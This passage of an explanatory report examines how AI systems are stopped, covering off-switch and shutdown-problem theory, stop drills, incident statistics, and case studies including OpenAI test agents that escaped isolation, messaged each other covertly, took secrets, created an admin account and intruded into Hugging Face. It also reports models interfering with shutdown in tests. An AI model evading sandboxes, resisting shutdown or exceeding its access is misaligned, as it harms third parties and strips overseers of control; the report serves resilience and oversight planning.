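| 99% | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

An agent that is certain about what people want gains nothing by deferring to them, even if it is wrong. An Arbital article describes a related "problem of fully updated deference", in which an agent that has learned everything it can about what people want no longer has a reason to let them correct it. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) shows that a programmer's error in describing what people might want can also remove the agent's incentive to obey a shutdown command.

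The other main objection is to the assumption that the human is perfectly informed and rational. Suppose the decision goes to one of the inattentive clerks from the earlier example, who catch only 5% of bad refunds. If the refund has a 60% chance of being good, deferring to the clerk is worth 6 − 0.4 × 0.95 × 20, or −1.6, so the agent would do better to switch itself off. Now suppose the agent is 95% sure that the refund is good, and the clerk decides wrongly 10% of the time, whether the refund is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 8.45, slightly less than the 8.5 for acting without asking.

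*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of beliefs and human mistakes, because those in the original paper are usually unrealistic. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the agent knows. Without that assumption, even an agent that shares a rational human's goals sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown, since it may know something the human doesn't.

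### Thornley's shutdown problem

Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) examines which preferences would make an agent try to influence its off switch. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), his argument relies on six assumptions, including that the agent's preferences don't depend on what else is on offer, and that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Two others are that the agent prefers higher chances of better results and that it plans by working backwards from its last choice.

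Thornley proves that, under these assumptions, a single preference can be enough to make the refund agent interfere with the button. If the agent can influence the button and prefers what it expects to happen without a press to what it expects with one, it will reliably prevent the press. If it has the opposite preference, it will reliably cause the press.

Thornley's proposed solution is an agent with preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. A refund agent of this kind would prefer issuing 1,200 refunds in an hour to issuing 1,000, but it would have no preference between running for one hour and running for two. It won't choose the longer run just because that run includes a few more refunds. By contrast, an agent that is indifferent because of exact compensation for its loss will change its choice for a single extra point.

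*Revisiting the shutdown problem* questions whether Thornley's theorem shows that shutdown would be catastrophically difficult. An agent can prefer to stay on without being able to prevent its shutdown. The theorem applies when the agent can influence the shutdown button. A refund agent with no access to the payment processor's switch, for example, can't stop the retailer from using it.

Turner and colleagues argue more broadly that agents with most possible goals would tend to avoid shutdown because staying on leaves more options open. If one of ten possible outcomes is shutdown and each is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, the agent avoids shutdown nine times in ten. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that facts about most possible goals reveal little about how a particular agent will behave, and that feasible technical solutions could remove the threat.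 Developers don't choose an agent's goals at random, so the nine-in-ten figure is not an estimate of how often real systems would resist shutdown.

Some models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests, according to research by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish that *ShutdownMod* (2026) cites.

### Testing a stop without the system's help

The retailer can design a good stop drill without settling these disputes. It has to test the stop while the agent is working, because an idle agent has no parallel payments that could still go through and no unfinished task that could lead it to interfere. The drill should begin in the middle of a batch, with some refunds awaiting approval and others already on their way to the payment processor.

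Staff should count what happens outside the agent. The processor's records show whether money moved, and the mail server shows whether customers received messages. The agent's own status and log are useful for comparison but can be wrong in the way Khan's tests revealed. If the processor holds payments for five minutes, staff have to keep counting for longer than that.

The retailer can measure two kinds of stop separately. In a cooperative stop, the agent receives a command and shuts itself down. In a forced stop, the payment processor rejects everything the agent sends. To test the forced stop, the retailer can replace the agent with a simple program that has the same credentials, ignores stop commands and keeps trying to send one-cent payments to a test account. Any payment that reaches the account after the stop counts as a failure.

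Suppose the retailer runs 60 drills of each kind, and payments continue after three of the cooperative stops but none of the forced ones. The retailer can be 95% confident that the forced stop fails less than 5% of the time. For the cooperative stop, that limit is about 12%. The retailer should use the forced stop's results to decide how much it could lose if the agent didn't obey.

A cooperative stop is still useful because, like a Category 1 stop on a machine, it can let the agent finish its current refund. After each forced stop, the retailer should also count the orders left half-finished and record how long staff take to correct them.

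## What happened when AI systems had to be stopped?

In a stop drill, the operator chooses when the fault happens and who is on duty. Real incidents test the stop without that preparation, but few have records that include times. One large study shows who or what stopped harmful AI systems, but finding out how long a stop took requires looking at individual cases.

### Who or what stopped harmful systems

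Perez examined 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalogue of harms and near misses involving AI. For each incident, Perez asked whether AI was central to the harm, what (if anything) stopped the system, and whether stopping it would have been feasible. Perez dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213.

Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, answered the questions without seeing each other's answers. Perez set the rules for settling disagreements before applying them and personally decided many of the hardest cases. The table shows how often the models agreed before disagreements were settled, along with kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance.

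| Question | Same answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Was AI central to the harm? | 91% | 0.47 |
| What stopped the system? | 80% | 0.46 |
| Would a stop have been feasible? | 60% | 0.32 |

Kappa is much lower than the raw agreement because most incidents have the same answer. Two coders who each chose "no stop" at random for 80% of incidents would agree on about 65% of them. The models can also agree on a wrong answer. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder incidents on which they had agreed and changed the answer in five.

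Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or 80%. The other 241 divide as follows.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A decision by the developer or another private organisation | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| A technical cutoff built into the system | 32 |

Only 13% of the stops came from a built-in cutoff, the usual meaning of "kill switch". Usually someone in an organisation had to decide to stop the system, as when Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016 within a day of its first racist posts.

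What counts as a stop is not always clear. Perez's rules exclude a withdrawal that comes after the harm is complete, so a shopping mall's decision to put away its security robots a few days after one hit a child counts as "no stop". But Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a car killed a pedestrian in 2018 counts as a stop, and it is hard to see how the two cases differ.

The 80% can't be used to estimate how often stops fail, mainly because a database of harms omits most of the stops that worked. Suppose 1,000 AI systems develop faults. Staff stop 900 of them before anyone is hurt, and nobody reports these. The other 100 do harm and enter the database, and somebody eventually stops 20 of them. The database would show a stop in 20% of incidents, although people had stopped 92% of the faulty systems. The database accepts near misses, but companies have little reason to publicise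 them.

### Whether more autonomous systems are harder to stop

Perez also sorted the systems by autonomy. "Agentic" systems, such as self-driving cars, pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision. "Assistive" systems help a person decide, and the rest are "non-agentic". The last two columns cover incidents in which a stop was possible but nobody had provided for it. The missing element was legal if the technology to stop the system existed but nobody had the authority to use it or make somebody else use it, and technical if somebody would have had to build it.

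| Type of system | Incidents | Share stopped | Missing element was legal | Missing element was technical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-agentic | 883 | 18% | 467 | 71 |
| Assistive | 210 | 23% | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 120 | 32% | 5 | 30 |

Across all three types, the missing element was legal in 506 cases and technical in 126. Much of the legal majority comes from one coding rule, which treats deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as legal gaps. Perez acknowledges that a reader who stresses how hard it is to screen such content reliably would call many of these cases technical.

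For agentic systems the missing element was usually technical, but this is weak evidence about software like the refund agent. Of the 30 technical gaps, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents. A car that fails to recognise a lorry in time needs better sensors, but a payment processor can already reject an agent's instructions.

People stopped the more autonomous systems more often. Perez found that this held after allowing for the type of harm, but could not tell whether institutions are warier of autonomous machines or those machines are more dangerous. Permits may also explain the pattern, since an agency can suspend a self-driving car's permit, but making a deepfake doesn't require one. Autonomy was the least reliable of the study's classifications, and a stop rate based on 120 incidents could easily be off by eight percentage points.

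Perez found only two incidents in which a system seemed to resist being stopped or corrected. In one, a Cruise robotaxi drove away from a police officer who had pulled it over. The data end in May 2026, so they exclude the two largest AI shutdowns of that summer.

### Knight Capital, 2012

The best-documented failure to stop an automated system quickly happened at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, and involved no AI model. The firm's software split customers' share orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market without anyone approving each one. In October 2013, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued an order explaining what went wrong.

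Knight Capital had installed new code on seven of its eight servers but missed the last one, which still contained a function the firm no longer used. On August 1, 2012, orders meant for the new code activated that old function. After the market opened at 9:30, the server kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. In about 45 minutes, Knight's software sent more than four million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm eventually lost over $460 million, more than $10 million for each minute of faulty trading.

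Starting at 8:01, 89 minutes before the first wrong trade, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived, so it missed the chance to stop when doing so would have cost almost nothing.

After 9:30, staff tried to repair the software while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate procedures for such an incident. Its order does not divide the 45 minutes into detection and decision, and the two probably overlapped, since staff could see that something was wrong before they understood what it was. Disconnecting the software from the market would not have required them to understand the problem.

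An automatic trigger could have stopped the trading much sooner. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that would stop trading. By the end, the firm had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold short another $3.15 billion. At the average rate of those trades, it would have passed the $2 million limit in less than a second.

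The fault left Knight holding those positions even after the orders stopped. Knight had to close them at whatever price it could get, and within days it needed a $400 million rescue from investors.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

In the next case, people outside the company ordered a stop, which worked but shut off far more than they had asked for. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could use. Fable 5 had extra software that passed requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

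Three days later, according to Perez, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down.

Those 90 minutes are a deadline, not a measured stop time, and they cover only the last part of the stop, from the order to the withdrawal. The government's stated reason was that someone had demonstrated a way around Fable 5's safeguards. If that weakness existed from the day of release, detection and decision together took up to three days, but the published accounts don't give separate times for each. It is also unclear what happened to work in progress. An agent halfway through a long task when the model was withdrawn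 could have left records half edited, as the refund agent would after a Category 0 stop.

The withdrawal was completely effective and completely unselective by KILLBENCH's two scores, because it cut off every user, not just those the government wanted to exclude. To be more selective, Anthropic would have needed to know its users' nationalities beforehand, and collecting that information has its own drawbacks.

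Whether this was a false stop is disputed. Anthropic argued that the method for bypassing the safeguards was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. The government has not disclosed a specific finding or published the order, so outsiders cannot check the reasons for it.

Restoring access took much longer than withdrawing it. The New York Times reported on June 26 that the government had loosened its restrictions on Mythos, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide again on July 1, after training a classifier to block the demonstrated method. Some users went without the model for 19 days. The harm was probably limited because Fable 5 had been public for only three days, too short for many businesses to come to depend on it. The same order could have done far more damage if firms had built the model into their work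 for a year.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. The test measured how well the agents could find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, but they got around both restrictions and went looking for solutions to the test.

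The timeline below comes mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026. Times are in UTC.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring alert leads staff to the test; they advise that stopping it is not required |
| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal software service, and takes the service offline |
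| July 7 | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| July 8, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11, 04:38 | Agents first obtain internal data from Hugging Face's servers |
| July 13, 14:14 | Last recorded action of the intrusion |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| July 19, 12:03 | Another alert at OpenAI |
| July 19, 17:37 | OpenAI starts stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |

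Hugging Face contained the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's reconstruction, which ends with the agents' last action on July 13 at 14:14. Hugging Face's security team had already cut network access by then, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). The last action came nearly 58 hours after the agents first accessed internal data.

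Most of those 58 hours probably passed before Hugging Face detected the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, dates the detection to "earlier this week" and says that the agents moved through the company's systems over a weekend. If the company detected them on the Monday, at least 43 hours had already passed. Its security tools had already picked up signs of the attack, but noze reports that nobody raised the severity of the alerts as they should have, so staff did not see how the alerts were connected. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

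The harm in this case did not build up at a steady rate, so multiplying a rate by the stop time would estimate it poorly. Of roughly 17,600 recorded actions, 44% took place on July 11, and cutting access at the end of that day would have prevented only 29% of them all. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed and led nowhere, but that those after July 11 included copying some of Hugging Face's private source code. Counting actions is therefore a poor substitute for assessing what they did.

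### The decision to let the test continue

OpenAI had a chance to stop its agents two weeks before they entered Hugging Face's systems. Staff responding to the June 27 alert worked out that agents in the test were using a software service as a message board and as a route into the network, but advised that the test could continue. The alert may have looked normal because agents that are supposed to practise hacking will set off security alerts, although OpenAI does not give this as the reason for the advice.

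Stopping the test that day might not have prevented the intrusion. On July 5, OpenAI did take the affected service offline, then rebuilt it, closed the weakness the agents had used and restarted the tests. The agents found another weakness and were back on the internet about 47 hours after the rebuilt service went live. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the leaders responsible for the response on July 5 did not know about the message board, though another team had seen it in late May.

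The response on July 19 was faster but still took five hours and 34 minutes from the alert to the first attempt to stop the tests. The agents kept working in the meantime. At 14:43 they read 956 secrets, such as passwords and digital keys, from one of OpenAI's own storage systems, and at 16:48 one of them created a new administrator account. Staff deleted that account eight hours later.

Stopping the work also took time. OpenAI had blocked all new runs of the test by July 20 and reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work involving the same family of models. On July 29 it found and shut down one more version it had missed. The company is now building a tool to halt tests across its systems by type of task or agent, which suggests staff lacked a quick and reliable way to do so in July.

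How long OpenAI took to stop its agents depends on which event you count from. The period in each row of the table ends on July 19 at 17:37, when staff began to stop the tests.

| Clock starts with | Time until OpenAI began to stop the tests |
|---|---|
| First internet access through the software service, May 26 | 54 days |
| First alert that staff traced to the test, June 27 | 22 days |
| Internet access after the rebuild, July 8 | 11.7 days |
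| First internal data from Hugging Face, July 11 | 8.5 days |
| The alert that led to the stop, July 19 | 5.6 hours |

A company that reported only the last row would appear to have responded within a working day. But its stop time is weeks under the definition used for the refund agent, which counts from the start of the fault. The intrusion into Hugging Face was over by then only because Hugging Face had ended it six days earlier.

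### OpenAI's 30-minute targets

After the incident, OpenAI set two targets of 30 minutes that are easy to confuse. Both apply to software that monitors the agents' written reasoning and their actions for signs of misbehaviour:

- OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after the software surfaces worrying activity.
- For the most severe alerts, it pages staff at any hour. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, it expects them to pause the activity.

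The two 30-minute targets cover only part of the total stop time. If notification took the full 30 minutes and staff then took their full 30 minutes, an hour would pass between the software's warning and the decision to pause. The total would also include the time before the software detects anything and the time needed to carry out the pause. OpenAI did not publish figures for how often staff meet the targets.

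Even so, an hour would have been a large improvement on July 19. With both targets met, staff would have decided to pause by 13:03, well before the agents read the 956 secrets. (The alert that day came from a different monitoring tool, so this assumes the same rule would have applied to it.)

The second target also requires a test to stop when staff are unsure, unless somebody can show that the alert is false. On June 27 the alert was accurate, and staff correctly identified what the agents were doing, but they judged it acceptable and let the test continue. The new rule would have helped only if OpenAI had already decided that unauthorised communication between agents was serious enough to stop a test. It is now drawing up a list of such triggers.

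OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the company improved that monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the result is only limited evidence that it would catch a different one. OpenAI is also working on software that would end a test automatically if the people it pages do not respond, and it eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without anyone's involvement.

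### Which part of the stop took longest

The table summarizes the published accounts of each stop, part by part. Command, propagation and draining share a column because no account separates them.

| Case | Clock starts | Detection | Decision | Carrying out the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | First wrong trade | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; about 45 minutes for all three |
| Anthropic | Release of Fable 5 | Unknown | Up to three days, including detection | 90 minutes or less, if it met the reported deadline |
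| Hugging Face | First internal data taken | Probably at least 43 of 58 hours | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI | First internet access in May | Soon after | Nearly eight weeks, with a partial stop in July | Hours for the tests, ten days for the last version of the model |

Where the record is good enough to tell, detection and decision took longest. OpenAI's delay is better classed as a failure of decision than of detection, though this is open to argument. The staff who responded on June 27 knew that agents were communicating and moving through the network in unauthorised ways, but OpenAI had no rule for acting on the alerts it received. The alternative is to say that the company only detected the fault on July 19, because the staff who saw the earlier signs did not recognise how serious they were. Knight's 97 unread emails are closer to a pure failure of detection.

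None of these accounts includes a stop time that the company had measured in advance. Knight could have timed how long it took to disconnect its software from the market. Anthropic could have worked out how many users it would have to cut off if a government barred some of them. Hugging Face could have sent itself a serious alert and timed how long it took to reach a person.

A stop drill at a weekend would have been useful. The intrusion ran from a Saturday to a Monday, and OpenAI's alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19 all fell on a Saturday or Sunday. Four events are too few to show that agents cause more trouble at weekends, but a retailer that holds all its stop drills on weekday afternoons won't find out how long its weekend staff take to stop an agent.

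The most useful measurement for OpenAI would have been how often staff stop a system when the evidence is real but ambiguous. A retailer can measure this by planting an ambiguous alert, such as "refunds up 40% since noon" during a sale, when the cause is a fault rather than the sale. If staff stop the refund agent after 12 of 20 planted alerts, the manager's part of the stop fails 40% of the time, not the 4% assumed earlier. If the monitoring software and the switch are as reliable as before, the whole stop would fail about 44% of the time, and a perfect switch would barely change that figure.

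## How much service is lost when the system is switched off?

A manager facing an ambiguous alert will find it easier to stop the refund agent if somebody has already worked out how much service would be lost. Most of the loss is delay, because customers keep asking for refunds while the agent is off and the people who stand in for it work more slowly. British and European financial regulators have a method for deciding how much disruption of this kind is tolerable. A shop can use the same method, although the regulators' rules don't apply to it.

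### How the rules for financial firms work

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/21 Operational resilience* (2021) sets out what Britain expects of banks and insurers. The FCA's *SYSC 15A Operational resilience* contains similar rules for financial firms, including some that provide payment services. Both concentrate on how a firm copes with disruption. A firm has to:

- identify its important business services, meaning services to people outside the firm whose disruption could do serious harm (the firm's own payroll doesn't count);
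- map the people, processes, technology, premises and information that each service depends on, including those of outside suppliers;
- set an impact tolerance for each service;
- test whether it could stay within that tolerance in "severe but plausible" scenarios, such as corrupted data, missing staff or the loss of a supplier.

The Prudential Regulation Authority defines an impact tolerance as the "maximum tolerable level of disruption" to an important business service. Every tolerance must include a length of time. A firm can add a measure of volume, such as how long the service may run below a given share of normal capacity. It should set the tolerance without considering how likely a disruption is, and make sure the tolerance holds at the busiest times. The Authority gives the example of a firm that looks after securities for investors. After six hours of disruption, its customers may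 be harmed because they can't settle their trades. After eight, damage to its reputation may threaten the firm itself. If the firm prepares to stay within the six-hour limit, it will also stay within the eight-hour one.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) addresses similar issues but concentrates on computer systems. Financial firms must analyse their tolerance for disruption, map the links between their systems and suppliers, and test their continuity plans at least once a year. All but the smallest must also keep spare capacity and practise switching over to it. According to Shelby's timeline, DORA has applied since January 2025, and the British rules came fully into effect the same year.

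People often confuse impact tolerance with two older targets, which concern a firm's systems rather than its customers.

| Measure | What it limits | Example for the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Impact tolerance | Disruption to the service, whatever the cause | No customer waits more than four hours for a refund |
| Recovery time objective | The time it takes to get a system working again | The refund agent is back within four hours |
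| Recovery point objective | How much recent data the firm can lose, expressed as a length of time | The retailer loses at most five minutes of refund records |

Five minutes of records covers 100 refunds worth $5,000. If those records are lost, the retailer may pay 100 customers twice. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects firms to choose recovery objectives that keep the service within its impact tolerance. But a firm can meet a recovery objective and still exceed the tolerance, as in the refund agent's case.

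### Four hours without the refund agent

Suppose customers ask for 1,200 refunds an hour, day and night. When the agent is switched off, forty people from other departments take over. They need half an hour to stop their own work and log in, and then each handles ten refunds an hour, for a total of 400 an hour. When the agent is switched back on, they return to their jobs and it runs at its top speed of 1,800 refunds an hour until the backlog is cleared. The table shows the effect of a four-hour stop.

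| Period | Refunds requested | Refunds completed | Backlog at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 30 minutes | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| Next 3 hours 30 minutes | 4,200 | 1,400 | 3,400 |
| Next 5 hours 40 minutes, with the agent back | 6,800 | 10,200 | 0 |

Engineers plot figures like these as a resilience curve, which shows how well a system performs at each moment. The service lost is the gap between normal and actual performance, added up over the stop:

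(1,200 × 0.5) + (800 × 3.5) = 3,400 refunds

*Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Cadet, Boboila and colleagues, 2025) describes a common variant that averages performance over the length of a mission. A refund service has no mission with a natural end, so the average depends on the period the retailer chooses. Over the four hours, the service ran at 29% of its normal rate. Over the 24 hours from the start of the stop, it completed every refund, so its average is 100% and does not show the stop. Cadet and colleagues found a similar problem in simulated attacks on computer networks. A single total for the whole attack did not show whether the network had recovered, and they got a clearer picture by dividing the attack into about ten intervals.

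The number of refunds lost also doesn't measure how long people waited. Customers waited about 16,800 hours in total, and 57% of that came after the agent restarted, so a retailer that closed the incident at the restart would miss that part.

If the retailer takes cases in the order they arrive, the customer at the front of the queue when the agent restarts has waited longest. The 3,400 people in the queue have asked since that customer did, at a rate of 1,200 an hour, so that customer has waited 2 hours 50 minutes. If the retailer took the newest cases first, the same stop would leave the earliest customer waiting 9 hours 40 minutes.

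The retailer can use this to find the longest stop it can tolerate. If cases are taken in order, a four-hour limit on waiting is equivalent to a backlog limit of 4,800 cases. The first half-hour adds 600 cases and each later hour adds 800, so the backlog reaches 4,800 after 5 hours 45 minutes. During an incident, the manager can watch the backlog on a screen instead of doing this calculation.

All this depends on the agent being able to work faster than usual after it restarts. If its top speed were 1,200 refunds an hour, the backlog of 3,400 would never shrink, and every later customer would also wait 2 hours 50 minutes. If the retailer's tolerance were two hours, it would be outside that tolerance, possibly for days, even though it had met its four-hour recovery time objective. Busy periods can also keep the backlog from shrinking. If customers ask for 1,800 refunds an hour after Christmas,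 the longest bearable stop falls to five hours, and after a stop that long, the wait stays at four hours for everybody until demand drops.

A better fallback extends the bearable stop, but a weak one adds little:

| Refunds the fallback handles per hour | Longest bearable stop |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 hours |
| 200 | 4 hours 42 minutes |
| 400 | 5 hours 45 minutes |
| 800 | 11 hours |
| 1,000 | 21 hours 30 minutes |

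Matei and Zhenirovskyy (2026), in *Resilience Quantification and Its Support for Operational Resilience*, build a general measure on the same idea. Their "resilience capacity" is the set of degradations under which a system still meets all its requirements. They tried it on a model of a factory line with about 110 machines and 40 types of part. In the model, a degradation is a fall in a machine's maximum output, and the requirement is to meet each week's demand. The line's score is the share of all possible combinations of degradations that it can tolerate. One drawback is that the score gives rare combinations as much weight as common ones. For the retailer, a fallback that could survive a year-long stop would get a much higher score for tolerating stops that will never happen.

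### A trustworthy system the firm can't do without

Shelby argues that firms neglect calculations like these for AI because the rules on trustworthy AI, such as the EU's AI Act, are separate from the rules on resilience. Different departments usually handle each set of rules and rarely keep a shared list, so a firm may check a model for bias without recording which services would stop if it disappeared.

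To close the gap, he proposes sorting a firm's uses of AI by how critical they are and by substitutability, meaning how easily the firm could deliver the service without them. A use is "substitutable" if the firm could switch to another model or provider with acceptable effort, "degradable" if the service could fall back on people or simpler software and stay within its impact tolerance, and "irreducible" if there is no workable fallback. Combining criticality and substitutability gives four tiers.

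| Tier | Criticality | Substitutability | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Irreducible | Tell the board, plan an exit and try to create an alternative |
| 2 | High | Degradable or substitutable | Set a tolerance for working without the AI and rehearse it |
| 3 | Low | Irreducible | Make sure no critical service comes to depend on it |
| 4 | Low | Substitutable | Ordinary monitoring |

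In one of Shelby's examples, a firm uses a language model to answer customers but still has enough contact-centre staff to take over, which puts the model in Tier 2. The danger is that the firm will cut those staff because the model works well, moving the model towards Tier 1 without anyone deciding to. In another example, a firm replaces a rule-based program for monitoring payments with a machine-learning model and scraps the old program, which puts the model in Tier 1 from the start.

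The tiers are a proposal, and Shelby illustrates them with invented examples instead of testing them on a real firm. He accepts that the classification is qualitative and suggests developing a numerical score for substitutability. A score would help because an agent's tier can change with the length of the stop, so a tier means little unless that length is stated. Assuming that refunds are critical to the retailer, the refund agent is degradable if the stop lasts five hours, because the fallback staff can keep every wait under four hours. If the stop lasts six hours, they can't, and the agent is irreducible.

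### Services that are available but wrong

An agent can also fail without stopping. Shelby describes silent degradation, in which the service is "continuously available and continuously wrong". A tolerance measured only in hours of downtime does not capture this kind of failure, so he would extend the tolerance to cover correctness.

Leach (2026) makes a similar case in *How AI is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency*, which he wrote for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, with contributions from the software company Rubrik. He observes that an agent can act on a wrong assumption hundreds of times while the dashboard shows that everything is running.

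The existing rules go further towards this than Shelby's account suggests. The Prudential Regulation Authority says that a service with "insufficient integrity" is outside its impact tolerance even if it continues. The European Union also instructed its financial supervisors to draft standards for testing what happens when a service's quality falls to an unacceptable level. Many firms probably lack the measurements, and they can't act on a limit for wrong answers if they don't count them.

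Counting correct refunds isn't enough either, because it leaves out the cost of wrong ones. In the earlier fault, a quarter of the agent's refunds are wrong, but it still completes 900 correct refunds an hour, compared with 400 for the fallback staff. On a resilience curve for correct refunds, leaving the agent on therefore looks better than switching it off. But each wrong refund costs $50, while a late one mostly just annoys the customer.

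Cadet and colleagues deal with this by weighting each kind of loss separately. To score a network under attack, they count the successful attacks on each important server, multiply that number by the harm the disruption causes, and weight the result by how much the defender cares about secrecy, availability and accurate data.

Weights let the retailer compare the two options. If the repair takes four hours, leaving the agent on costs 1,200 × $50, or $60,000. Switching it off makes customers wait a total of 16,800 hours, which is cheaper unless each hour of a customer's delay costs the retailer more than about $3.57. The Prudential Regulation Authority recognises that in banking, too, continuing a service can do more harm than suspending it if the firm can't rely on its data.

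Checking that the agent works again also takes time. Leach argues that a firm hasn't recovered a system until it has validated the system's behaviour, and recommends a separate target for restoring trust. If the repair takes four hours and the checks take two more, the stop lasts six hours, which is 15 minutes longer than the retailer can tolerate. British guidance discourages the manager from skipping the checks to meet that limit, because the FCA says a firm should generally not keep to its tolerance if that would increase the risk of harm to its clients. The FCA allows a firm to bring back a degraded service early, but usually only when the benefits outweigh those of waiting for a full repair.

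### How a fallback stops working

A fallback that worked last year may not work now, even if the written plan hasn't changed. The forty people at the retailer may change jobs, forget the procedure or never learn about new products. If ten leave and the other thirty take nine minutes over each refund instead of six, the fallback handles 200 refunds an hour, and the longest bearable stop falls by more than an hour, to 4 hours 42 minutes. Shelby calls a fallback "fictional" if the firm has closed down the manual process or let it decay. He argues that human oversight protects a service only if the people are available, can still do the work without the AI, and practise often enough.

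A second AI model doesn't lose its skill in this way, but it may depend on the same supplier as the first. Leach warns that two options that look separate on paper may rely on the same model, cloud company or connecting software. Suppose each of two models is unavailable 1% of the time. If their outages are independent, both are down together for less than an hour a year. If a tenth of each model's downtime comes from a cloud company they share, both are down together for about nine and a half hours a year.

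A backup model doesn't help either if it has the same fault. The refund agent went wrong because somebody changed its instructions. If the backup uses the new instructions, it will probably pay the wrong customers too. The retailer should keep the last instructions known to work, and it might do better to keep an older rule-based program that doesn't use them.

One supplier can also support many services that are not critical individually. In Shelby's example, a single provider's model answers customers, runs internal tools and reads documents for new accounts. Losing the provider would disrupt all of these at once, so Shelby would assess the provider as well as each use. The retailer's forty stand-ins might need the same model for their ordinary jobs, or have to cover for it in three departments at once.

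If many firms lose a model together, as they did when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026, they may all try to switch to the same alternative. A firm can't see this risk from its own records. The European Union therefore makes financial firms consider, before signing a contract for a critical function, whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether they already depend on it for other critical functions. These firms also need a tested plan for leaving the supplier. European supervisors can designate a supplier as critical to the whole sector, judging how replaceable it is by the number of real alternatives and the time and money needed to move. Shelby notes that the British Treasury has a similar power. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* quotes a security executive who thinks smaller companies are the most exposed because they have less money to spread across several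 models.

### When continuity measures undo a stop

Measures that protect a service from accidents can also make it harder to shut down deliberately. Sourbut's essay *Can't we just unplug it?* lists six properties that make systems hard to shut down. Four concern how quickly a system gains power or does harm, whether it does so unnoticed, how it defends itself, and how it spreads. The other two, robustness and dependence, are common in ordinary business software.

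Sourbut uses "robustness" to mean that a system has no single point of failure. Software engineers aim for this, and some even plan for somebody pulling out a power cable. But anyone who wants to switch the system off then has to find and switch off every spare copy too.

Suppose the refund agent runs as ten copies, and a supervising program restarts any copy that stops responding. This is useful after a crash, but the program also restarts copies that staff have stopped deliberately. If staff switch off one copy every ten seconds and each restarts after thirty, no more than three will be off at once. Switching automatically to another provider causes a similar problem. If the retailer cancels its access to the first provider's model to stop the agent, the software connects to the second provider and the agent keeps paying refunds.

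The retailer can fix both faults by giving the supervising program a record of deliberate stops, which it must check before restarting anything. The retailer should also have a separate switch at the payment processor that covers every copy of the agent. This switch is deliberately a single point of failure, so the retailer has to decide what happens when it breaks. Suppose the processor can't read the switch's setting 0.05% of the time. If it holds payments whenever this happens, refunds stop needlessly for about four hours a year. If it pays instead, any attempt to stop the agent during those hours will fail. For the retailer, delaying refunds is the better choice. A hospital might decide differently about a system that dispenses urgent medicines.

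The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires the firms it covers to keep redundant systems and to build networks that they can cut off instantly to prevent a problem from spreading.

Sourbut points out that switching off a system harms the people who rely on it, which gives them a reason to resist. Sourbut expects this harm to people who depend on AI, including emotionally, to be the first serious obstacle to switching it off. It is also unclear who "we" are in "can't we just unplug it?" At the retailer, the security manager may want to stop the agent, while the head of customer service, whose targets depend on fast refunds, wants to wait for more evidence.

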